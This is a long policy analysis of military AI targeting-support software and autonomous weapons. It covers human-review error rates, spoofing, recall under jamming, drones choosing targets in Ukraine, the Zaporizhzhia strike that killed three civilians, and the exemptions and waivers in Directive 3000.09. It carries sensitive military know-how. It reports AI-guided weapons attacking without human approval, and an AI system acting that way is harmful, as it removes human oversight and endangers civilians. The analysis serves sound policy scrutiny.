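| Protection against spoofing | Protection for messages, less for what sensors see |
| A way to recall or abort | Available for some drones while the radio link works |
| Testing of the chain without a person in it | Not shown |
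| New legal and policy approval | None |

The idea of letting software match targets to weapons without an operator is at least three decades old. Hughes (1995), in *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*, wrote that the software could check an incoming target against the commander's priorities and pair it with a weapon, and that its designers planned for it to run with "no operator intervention" at the corps headquarters. But letting headquarters software act without approval removes only the people at headquarters. In Palantir's aircraft example, the pilot would still have to release the missile. To remove the pilot as well, an air force would need an aircraft that accepts a release command from outside the cockpit. The change would be much smaller for a drone like Lumberjack, because it has no crew on board.

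A faster link between recommendations and fire control doesn't make target recognition more reliable, because it passes on wrong labels as quickly as right ones. How reliable the software must be to replace human reviewers depends on how many of its errors they catch. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of the software's targets were wrong. If reviewers caught 80 per cent of those errors, the software would have to cut its error rate to 2.2 per cent to do as well without them, but only to 9.1 per cent if they caught 10 per cent. Poor review therefore makes it easier to argue for removing review altogether.

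The available evidence doesn't show how far the software is from either figure. In an Air Force account of an experiment with machine-generated plans, a senior officer said that "some were viable and some were not" and that more testing should raise the share of usable ones (U.S. Air Force). These were plans of action rather than target labels, but a system that acts without approval would also have to choose the right weapon.

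An enemy can spoof a targeting system, meaning trick it with false information, by sending fake messages or showing its sensors a fake object. Efforts to link targeting systems to weapons have done more to counter fake messages. Link 16 resists jamming and includes message and transmission security, according to MITRE's *Link 16 Interoperability* (2024). At Ivy Mass, an Army team attacked the network with cyber and electronic warfare to find its weaknesses. Neither measure helps when a sensor is looking at a fake object. The algorithm in the 2020 exercise was right to find the inflatable tank, which was the intended target, but armies also use inflatable tanks as decoys to draw fire. A decoy could also fool an analyst, though a suspicious analyst can ask for another sensor to check.

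An operator can't recall an artillery shell after firing it, but can redirect a drone as long as the radio link lasts. Lumberjack's links are meant to allow this. However, jamming, a main reason for removing the need for human approval, also blocks the recall command. Designers can program the drone to abort when it loses contact, which protects against mistakes but wastes the mission. If the drone continues instead, operators can't recall it under jamming, the situation that made autonomy attractive.

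Exercises in which people approve the targets can test whether messages arrive and weapons respond, but not what the chain does when nobody corrects it. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 2.2 per cent, testers would need about 135 targets in a row without a mistake, because 0.978¹³⁵ is just under 0.05. The targets would also have to be independent and resemble those of a real war, and a single mistake would mean a longer test. Software updates add to the testing. Barone reports that Lumberjack can take on new AI models within hours, so it may fly with a model that hasn't passed the test.

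The Pentagon is still working on testing standards for its command software. Its 2027 budget request includes more than $2 billion for the software, up from about $240 million planned for 2026, and officials wrote that the money would help "establish rigorous testing and evaluation standards", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). Officials expect to set common standards while expanding the software's use, though the current software may already have been tested.

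Better data links do not affect whether law and policy allow an armed force to let a weapon select its own targets, or the senior review that Directive 3000.09 can require.

Software permission is the only missing piece that is physically necessary. A force could replace the operator's click with a rule if it accepted more strikes on wrong targets and decoys, and more that it couldn't call off. Critics who say the remaining step is small are therefore most accurate about a force that is desperate or doesn't care about such errors. A force that intends to keep its present standards mostly lacks evidence and authority, which connecting more systems doesn't provide.

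### How the same link can hold back a strike

Defenders of integration can point out that software that passes targets to weapons can also block them. Hughes described how AFATDS would handle an enemy missile that headquarters wanted to destroy quickly. The software pairs the target with a weapon, finds that the path of the attack would cross a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft, and shows an amber warning. If the operator accepts the mission, the software asks an Army team at the air operations centre for approval. The mission goes to the firing unit only if someone there approves it.

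The corridor protected pilots rather than civilians, but software could enforce a no-strike list of hospitals and schools in the same way, by refusing to send any target within a set distance of a listed building until a second person agrees. With a paper map or a phone call, someone has to remember to check. Hughes was writing about an army that still coordinated attacks with manual charts and "long phone calls".

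A second approval helps much more if the second person looks at the evidence independently. If one reviewer catches 80 of 100 wrong targets, 20 remain. A second reviewer who is equally good, and whose mistakes are independent of the first's, would catch 16 of those, leaving four. If the second reviewer sees that the first has approved and simply agrees, all 20 remain. Two people who look at the same yellow box and ranking would probably leave between four and 20.

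Approval software can also record when a target appeared on a reviewer's screen, what the reviewer opened and when the reviewer approved the target. An armed force could use these records to calculate review times and rejection rates, and investigators could use them after a strike like the one on the school in Minab. The records would show that someone approved a target in four seconds, but not whether the reviewer had already spent an hour on it elsewhere.

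These protections depend on current data. The draft Maven manual warns that out-of-date maps of restricted areas can lead soldiers to fire on their own side, and tells them to check with whoever set the restriction. A no-strike list that still showed the Minab school as part of a military base would not have stopped the strike on it.

Human approvals also depend on who controls the settings. Hughes's example of the AFATDS design had two human decisions, and he expected one of them, the corps operator's, to disappear. Palantir lets its customers choose the degree of automation, so an armed force can require two approvals in peacetime and one in war. A log of changes to those rules, as well as of individual strikes, would at least record who removed an approval and when.

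## Autonomy that entered weapons by other routes

Most weapons that can already select and attack targets by themselves developed separately from targeting-support software. Some are defensive guns and missiles designed before modern targeting software existed. Others are drones whose makers wanted them to keep working after jamming cut the radio link. An armed force could also reach autonomous engagement by switching off the approvals in its targeting software, but the more often weapons become autonomous in other ways, the weaker the claim that targeting support leads to autonomy.

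### Defences that fire by themselves

Engineers at Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, according to SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). Such systems still work in much the same way. A radar detects an object, a computer checks its movement against fixed criteria, and the fire control system aims a gun or missile at it. SIPRI found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defences. The Project on Ethical Autonomy (2015), at the Center for a New American Security, counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing operator-supervised autonomous defences, a narrower class that includes Aegis, Patriot and the Dutch Goalkeeper gun.

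Armed forces accepted this mainly because warning times were short. The project's working paper explains that a person couldn't approve each engagement in time to defend effectively. SIPRI reports that Britain's Rapier system takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. An incoming missile flying at 700 metres a second covers about 4 kilometres in that time, and would cover 14 kilometres in the 20 seconds that the Israeli officer described spending on each Lavender target.

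The targets are also easy to recognise. SIPRI explains that these systems generally identify a threat by its trajectory and speed. For example, the computer controlling the Phalanx, a gun that defends American ships, checks whether an object is getting closer. It needs no labelled photographs to do this, and few civilian objects fly towards a warship at the speed of a missile. Such criteria can still fail when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace, as in the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003.

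Even campaigners against autonomous weapons have treated these defences as less troubling. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that they raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* points out that they usually stay in one place, near their operator, and respond only to fixed types of target.

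Offensive targeting rarely meets these conditions. A lorry carrying ammunition can look like one carrying flour, it may be parked, and the attacker usually has minutes or hours to decide. Armed forces have also limited automatic defences where mistakes were more likely. At sea, the Phalanx can engage fast attack boats as well as missiles, but its land-based counterpart, the Centurion, engages only incoming projectiles. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the higher risk, on land, of collateral damage and of attacking the wrong target.

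Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force officer, told Task & Purpose that land mines can't distinguish friend from foe and are hard to recall, yet the US military has long used them. Armed forces have therefore sometimes accepted weapons that fire by themselves but cannot recognise a target.

Guided weapons for attack developed differently. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. It could have searched for ships by itself, but the Project on Ethical Autonomy explains that crews found a ship first, because a torpedo fired into empty sea would have been wasted. Homing missiles are used in the same way.

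Automatic engagement stayed mostly in defence during these decades, but this is weaker evidence that restraints last than defenders of the approval step might claim. Until recently, a weapon that searched for its own targets on land would have performed badly, so armed forces gave up little by not using one. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concluded in 2025 that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine, primarily because the technology wasn't good enough. The restraint therefore hasn't been tested against the military advantage that critics expect will lead armed forces to abandon it.

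### Drones that lose their radio link

Pilots typically steer small attack drones by watching their video over a radio link. Jamming tends to be worst close to the target, so the link often fails when the pilot needs it most. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software keeps the drone pointed at that object for the rest of the flight. The drone is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 because a person has selected the target. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones work similarly. According to Outlook India (2026), the operator picks the incoming drone and orders the attack, and the interceptor does most of the rest.

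Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, found that Ukrainian forces often need one or two drones per target with AI instead of eight or nine without it, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. A unit that uses two drones per target instead of nine can attack more than four times as many targets with the same stock. If most of that gain comes from better guidance, armed forces can have it while people still choose the targets.

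Terminal guidance doesn't help if jamming covers the whole route, because the pilot never sees the target and so can't mark it. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic-warfare specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, expects jamming to make satellite navigation impossible across all of Russia, as it already does in Ukraine, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). He thinks Russia's long-range Shahed drones will eventually use AI to identify targets. A designer can load a building's location into such a drone and have it navigate there by camera, but to hit a moving target, the drone has to recognise it on arrival.

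Stepanenko (2025) writes in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that the benefits Russia and Ukraine seek from AI drones include getting around jamming and depending less on human operators. Russia's V2U drone is one result. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian examinations of intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software but not the parts an operator would need to control the drone. On the battlefield, V2Us appeared to select targets independently and coordinate with each other through visual markings.

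Critics fear this kind of progression, in which each step makes the next one smaller. But this one began with pilots steering weapons over a video link, rather than with a targeting cell working from a list of recommendations. Jamming drove it forward, and would have given an army with no decision support system the same reason to take each step.

Ukraine may already have taken the last step to autonomous engagement. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim, published in June 2026, that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and that the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The article includes the caveat "if confirmed". In Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, a Ukrainian defence-industry figure named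 Kokhanovskyy said the operators had no connection to the drones and couldn't see their video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. On that account, the operators did not need the drones to tell soldiers from civilians because they chose an area where they were willing to have anything attacked, so the only safeguard was their knowledge of who was there.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

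On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a building beside it and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times investigated the strike and reported in August that an AI system had guided the drone. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, explains in its detailed summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), that the findings came from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage.

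According to investigators, operators chose the petrol station before the flight, and the drone's software was to pick the exact object to hit as it approached. They think this object was the station's propane tanks, because the software had learned to recognise such tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round the building.

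Each piece of evidence supports a different part of this account.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six sent radio signals | Nobody was steering them | A drone on a programmed route needs no antenna either |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage, which Nvidia identified from photographs | The drones could process images on board | The same computer could be there only for navigation |
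| Stored images of the terrain | The drones could find their way without satellite signals | Navigation isn't target selection |
| Code that showed which types of object the software could recognise and attack | The software could choose a target | The description comes from the Ukrainian side |

The code matters most, since the other findings would also fit a drone that flew to fixed coordinates. The Polish newspaper article *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* (Rzeczpospolita) makes this point about the missing antennas.

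It is also unclear whether the evidence came from the drone that killed the three people. Times reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three doesn't appear in the Times article, although Ukrainian officials said they had read the computer of the drone that struck the city. The Insider describes computers from the wreckage of other drones. Bondar said that, if the findings hold, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. Russia hasn't publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

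There is therefore strong evidence that Russia was flying drones able to choose among objects. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, had also reported many such Molniyas over the city and warned that they might evade ordinary drone detectors. The evidence that the fatal drone chose its own target in its last seconds is good but less direct.

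Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports analysts' view that the strike crossed a dangerous threshold because machines now determine what counts as a legitimate target. This view goes further than the findings, since people decided to attack a petrol station in a city. If the station was the target, the software only picked an aim point on it, which is close to terminal guidance. If the target was a propane tank, the operators chose a place and a type of object, and the drone was autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Knowing what the drone would have done at a station without tanks would help to show which was the target, but neither Meduza nor The Insider describes that.

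The deaths occurred because the drone hit a wall on the way to its apparent target, not because it misidentified something. A pilot with live video might have steered round the building or called off the attack, so the missing radio link probably made the strike more dangerous even if the software recognised the tanks perfectly.

Meduza's account doesn't mention any software that recommended the station to the operators. It also doesn't mention any such software in the related tests it reports, by Russia in Zaporizhzhia since May and by Ukraine in Crimea.

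### Project Agincourt and the planned command

American plans for autonomous weapons also have their own offices, nine years after the Pentagon founded Project Maven. On 30 September 2026, Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command and signed a memorandum creating Project Agincourt, the team that is to set up the command. According to The Straits Times, his reasons were that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread low-cost precision weapons, and that the United States needs quantity as well as quality. The obvious model was the war in Ukraine, where drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties. The reported reasons concern the price and number of weapons, not a shortage of time to approve targets.

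The project has broad powers but controls little money directly. According to the National Law Review, its office will recommend how to divide investment among the armed services, test a new way of buying equipment and draw up the plan for the command. The services will probably keep most of the funds and do the buying themselves.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run Project Agincourt, issued a one-page memo on 30 November. The memo gave them until the end of December to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress and until 7 January 2027 to nominate its first permanent commander. The command is to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. At the start of December, its mission had official approval, but the command itself didn't yet exist.

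Congress hadn't settled its part in creating the command either. The National Law Review explains that the president can create a combatant command under existing law, as Donald Trump did with Space Command in 2019, but that the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. But Vincent writes that the command itself needs authorisation in law. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would set up a similar body, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't pass legislation, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

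None of this shows that the command will field weapons that select their own targets. The memo describes the command's mission as leading the department in "autonomous warfare", but the equipment it mentions is "unmanned capabilities", a term that also covers remotely piloted drones. Project Agincourt is therefore better evidence of a separate institutional route into the US military for drones than for autonomous engagement.

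In the Army, weapons that gained autonomy by other routes may be linked to AI targeting support. On 1 October its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered that "autonomous fires" and systems for reconnaissance and target acquisition be fielded faster, by fiscal year 2028. Artillery units already receive data from Maven, so an autonomous launcher could take its targets from the same data.

### What the routes share

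The best reply available to critics is that targeting support can contribute to autonomous weapons without becoming autonomous itself. Both need sensors, labelled images, recognition models and people who trust the results. On this view, work on targeting support makes every later autonomous weapon cheaper and better, even if air defence became autonomous first and drones became autonomous because of jamming.

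The evidence is best for data. Ukraine gives more than 100 companies access to combat footage through the Brave1 Dataroom so that they can train AI to hunt enemy drones, according to a post that Tom's Hardware reproduces. The footage includes thermal and ordinary video, shot by day and night. In principle, staff who confirm or reject labels in a system like Maven produce even more useful data, because they record which labels were wrong. Whether any armed force has used such records to train a weapon isn't public.

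Data also moves from one weapon to another without passing through a headquarters. Beskrestnov says in Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, a Romanian report from July 2026, that Russia had been using the V2U to train its neural network and that he had now found the same setup, a camera and a computer with no control antenna, on a Molniya. The training may not need much battlefield data. Rzeczpospolita reports that Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the Times that the software in the Zaporizhzhia drones had learned to track particular objects in virtual reality.

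Russia is the clearest example of targeting support and autonomy developing side by side. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes Glaz/Groza, software that turns drone footage into targeting data for artillery and cuts the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. Civilian engineers and volunteers did much of the work on such tools, and civilian engineers also experimented with the Molniya drone. The Russian military rates its image-processing AI as fairly mature and has prioritized target recognition and guiding drones in the last part of an attack. The two efforts therefore share a technology and a community of developers, but this doesn't show that a model or dataset passed from Glaz/Groza to a drone.

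Much of the technology that targeting software and autonomous drones share comes from outside the armed forces. Nvidia sells the Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars, to students and start-ups. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile, and United24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* describes another Nvidia computer in a Shahed. If civilian robotics supplies both targeting software and autonomous drones, the two would advance together even if neither helped the other, and an army that gave up targeting support could still buy the parts for an autonomous drone.

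A direct link between targeting support and autonomous weapons is easier to establish where one company works on both. In the Army's test of the Lumberjack drone, Palantir's software went from the targeting cell to a weapon, though only in a single exercise.

The idea that trust in targeting software carries over to autonomous weapons has the least evidence. Patriot crews came to rely on automatic engagement because of that system's reputation and their drills, not because they had used targeting software. The experiments on soldiers measured whether people accept a recommendation, not whether working with recommendations makes them more willing to let a weapon act alone. Using the software could also reduce trust, since an analyst who has rejected hundreds of false "launcher" labels has good reason to keep a person in the chain. An armed force could test this by asking its targeting staff,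 before and after a year with the software, which attacks they would let a weapon make without them.

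## Rules and doctrine at the boundary between support and autonomous engagement

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers any American weapon that can choose its own targets, whether it began as an air-defence gun, a guided drone or part of a targeting platform. The directive is the main written safeguard against going from recommending targets to attacking them without human approval. Because it is an internal policy, the department can rewrite or waive it. Its effect depends on what triggers its checks, who can waive them and who would find out if they did.

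### Two rounds of approval

The strictest check is senior review. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 text, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the US military. Before the weapon enters operational use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

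Before development, the officials examine the design. It must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and account for risks to anything that isn't a target. The weapon must also finish each attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request input from its operator. A jammed drone can't request input, so it would have to break off. Before fielding, the officials look for evidence that the weapon has been tested realistically, including against enemy countermeasures, that its operators are trained, that it can be monitored in service, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. They also need a completed weapons legal review, which checks that forces can use the weapon lawfully.

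Senior review also applies when someone turns an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one, for example by replacing a drone operator's click with an automatic rule. If the rule runs in headquarters software and an ordinary missile carries out the strike, the missile's class is less clear, but another clause probably covers the case. Under that clause, commanders need specific approval to use a semi-autonomous weapon outside the directive's exemptions, and the exemption for such weapons assumes that an operator selected the target.

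Neither round of approval applies to early research. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments, was the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy when it revised the directive. He told reporters that the directive doesn't cover science and technology work. According to Breaking Defense, even the most advanced American programmes were still at that stage in 2023. The directive's definition of fielding also excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so the Lumberjack drone's simulated strikes in the 101st Airborne's exercise needed no fielding approval, whether a person or software chose the targets.

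The review procedure is poorly suited to weapons with frequent software updates. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Lumberjack can reportedly take on new AI models within hours, and senior officials can't review a weapon that often. Either most updates will count as minor, and the weapon in service will gradually diverge from the one officials approved, or reviews will delay the updates.

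### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon skip senior review, though they still need testing and a legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and engage equipment rather than people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again by engaging equipment
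- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The exemption for defending bases and crewed platforms allows Patriot and Aegis to fire automatically. A semi-autonomous weapon loses its exemption if it has a built-in autonomous mode, even if nobody has switched that mode on. The Altius drones can reportedly complete a mission unaided, so their eligibility for the semi-autonomous exemption depends largely on whether that ability counts as an intended mode.

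The 2023 revision added the defence of uncrewed vehicles to the list of uses exempt from senior approval. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". In his example, a robot dog transporting supplies could carry an automatic cannon without senior approval. If it wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could open fire as long as it aimed at the tanks, even though they have people inside them.

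The revision also exempted defences supervised remotely over a network. Breaking Defense interprets this to mean that such a weapon may still fire if the network fails and nobody on site can see what it is doing. That is in tension with the definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which requires that operators be able to intervene. The directive doesn't state what should happen if they lose that ability.

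Whoever is buying a weapon first judges whether it is exempt from senior review. The directive calls for a written record of that judgement before formal development and again before fielding. A working group of officials from across the department can advise, but only when a service asks. If a service wrongly classed a weapon as semi-autonomous, the record would therefore stay in its own files and not reach the senior reviewers.

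The deputy secretary of defence can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if any one of the four reviewing officials requests it. The directive neither defines urgent need nor limits how long a waiver lasts. The general duties to test the weapon, review its legality and allow for human judgement still apply under a waiver, but the senior officials no longer check that they have been met. Two people can therefore suspend the strictest part of the policy in wartime, which is when restraints will fail according to the critics' fourth premise.

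### A review with no public record

In 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The outlet wrote that this could mean either that no programme had yet combined a high degree of autonomy with the power to kill, or that some had and the deputy secretary had waived the review for them.

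The explanation without waivers fits what was publicly known, since the leading American programmes were still experiments four years later. If it is right, developers may have kept a person in control to avoid review by three senior officials, in which case the requirement restrained them even though no review took place. Or they may have described their weapons in whatever terms kept them exempt. An outside observer could not tell which had happened.

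The Pentagon has since become less open. When campaigners asked in January 2023 how it had used the procedure, it said it couldn't comment on specific weapons, according to Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The change from its earlier answer of "none" could mean that a weapon had entered the review, or only that officials had grown more careful. No approval or refusal has been made public, so nobody outside the department can say how strict the reviewers are.

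People who follow the policy closely didn't expect its requirements to be an obstacle. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the 2023 text was meant "to give a green light to commanders and project managers", because it replaced a vague process with a flowchart they could follow. Wareham called it "not a policy of self-restraint", and Horowitz acknowledged that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. It does slow the adoption of autonomous weapons and put senior officials' names on the decision, which may restrain their use if those officials fear being blamed for a disaster.

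### What governs support software

The directive doesn't cover the Maven Smart System, because Maven isn't a weapon, and it exempts the semi-autonomous missile that strikes a Maven-approved target from senior review. A target can therefore go from detection to impact without the directive requiring any senior official to examine how people and software divide the work. The directive calls for clear, readily understandable controls on the weapon, but this doesn't apply to the Maven screen where an analyst approves the target.

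The standard of "appropriate" human judgement also sets no minimum. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions within one system. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a target therefore would not clearly breach the standard.

Armed forces can shorten human reviews without anyone's approval, but replacing even a 20-second review with an automatic rule requires two rounds of senior approval and a legal review. A commander who wants speed therefore has reason to keep a brief human review, and the directive does more to keep the approval step in place than to keep it thorough. This also makes a formal switch to autonomy less likely than the critics' argument suggests, at least while the radio link works.

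The rules for choosing targets are mostly in joint targeting doctrine. The Pentagon updated the doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but the latest public edition dates from 2018, even though the document isn't classified. The public learned of the April 2026 revision only in June, from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

According to Bloomberg, which reviewed the text, it urges caution about over-reliance on AI output "without human oversight" and holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, and for obeying the law of war. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting warns that automation is no replacement for human thinking. The chapter on the future calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide them. None of the passages Bloomberg reported sets a minimum review time.

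The Joint Staff said the revision resulted from a multi-year process and pointed to its larger section on reducing civilian harm, so it probably wasn't a rushed response to the war with Iran. On the day Bloomberg published its report, the Pentagon also announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. The Pentagon is therefore introducing these tools before the guidelines that, according to the doctrine, they need.

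Below doctrine there are only principles, such as the six tenets for responsible AI in a 2021 Pentagon memo, which include testing and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked officials on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets, how they were applying the tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations.

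The sample was only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that teaches its staff about the guidelines. It had filled three by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. The tenets could lose their effect without being repealed. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that they are "a memo" and not a department instruction.

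### The revision that the White House ordered

On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of it.

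The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and no public report of a revised directive had appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or finished the text without releasing it. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so if the Pentagon met the deadline, the committees should have known by early October. The 2023 edition was public, but the law doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the next one.

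The instructions for the revision don't settle its direction, but the context suggests looser rules. According to *The NDAA*, a guide to AI in American defence legislation (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), Pete Hegseth had issued an AI strategy in January that contained the line "speed wins" and treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect AI. The directive also needs to cover his new Autonomous Warfare Command. At present the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must submit weapons for senior review. Vincent reports that Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities". If it develops weapons itself, the revised directive would have to require it to submit them for the same review.

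Any loosening of the rules would probably appear in the exemptions. In 2023 Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", yet they included two new exemptions, for networked defences and uncrewed vehicles. A new text could keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the three signatures and the flowchart, but add a fifth exemption that covers many more weapons.

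Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and a Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask whether anyone had analysed the risks. His letter focused on friendly fire, harm to allies and the consequences if an accident led a host country to close its bases. He also warned that an enemy could cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. These are military arguments for keeping the review, and they may carry more weight in the Pentagon than ethical ones. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. The week after he wrote, he hadn't heard back, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

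Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 text, told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about a revision because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. That is reasonable for visible failures, such as a weapon crashing or hitting friendly forces. It is less reassuring for strikes on the wrong targets, which a force may never discover, or may discover only after months of work by journalists and investigators.

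A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 text does not require this, though the statement may well describe current practice. Such a practice is a weaker safeguard than a written rule because officials can change it without amending the directive.

### What Congress has required and proposed

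Congress has so far imposed reporting requirements. The 2024 defence act introduced a duty to report changes to the directive. The 2025 act requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the notice must be unclassified, but can have a classified annex, and must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last.

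The waiver notice largely removes the ambiguity of the 2019 statement for future cases, since the committees should learn of it if the deputy secretary waives senior review. However, they are told only afterwards, when the weapon may have been in use for weeks. The notice also covers only waivers, so if a service decides that a weapon is exempt from review, there is nothing to report.

A less noticed provision of the 2026 act also covers support software. It requires the Pentagon to write a standard method for assessing the AI it uses by June 2027, and to assess every major system, meaning one that at least 500 people in the department use in a year, by January 2028. Maven should easily qualify. Congress didn't set a pass mark or ask for an assessment of how well people catch the software's errors. Tools with fewer users, such as one used by a single targeting cell, don't have to be assessed.

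The drafts of the 2027 act go further. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version that would write the senior review into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by reissuing a directive. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), this version would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end an attack, and that the weapon have a fail-safe for manual control and keep records of its target selection data and logic. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

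The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so its purpose isn't to stop autonomous weapons. An operator-supervised weapon, which can attack without prior approval, would meet the draft's requirement for supervision and the power to intervene, so an armed force could drop the approval step for every strike and still comply. Read strictly, though, the draft might rule out weapons that keep attacking after they lose their radio link, because nobody could then intervene. Jamming is one of the strongest military reasons for removing the human decision, so this may be the draft's most important effect, if officials and courts read it that way.

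NOTUS adds that the draft would forbid planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but doesn't describe what that means. The draft would therefore apply the directive's vague central phrase to support software. It would also require the Pentagon's test office to make sure that weapons work against an adaptive enemy, though the administration has asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

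The House committee's version would address the gap by having the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* lists operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and engagement recommendations among the uses the extended directive would cover. Those uses include nearly everything Maven does. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the proposal a "big change". He argued that the old process brought together many planners with different expertise, who checked one another's work, while nobody can easily see how an AI system weighed the same factors.

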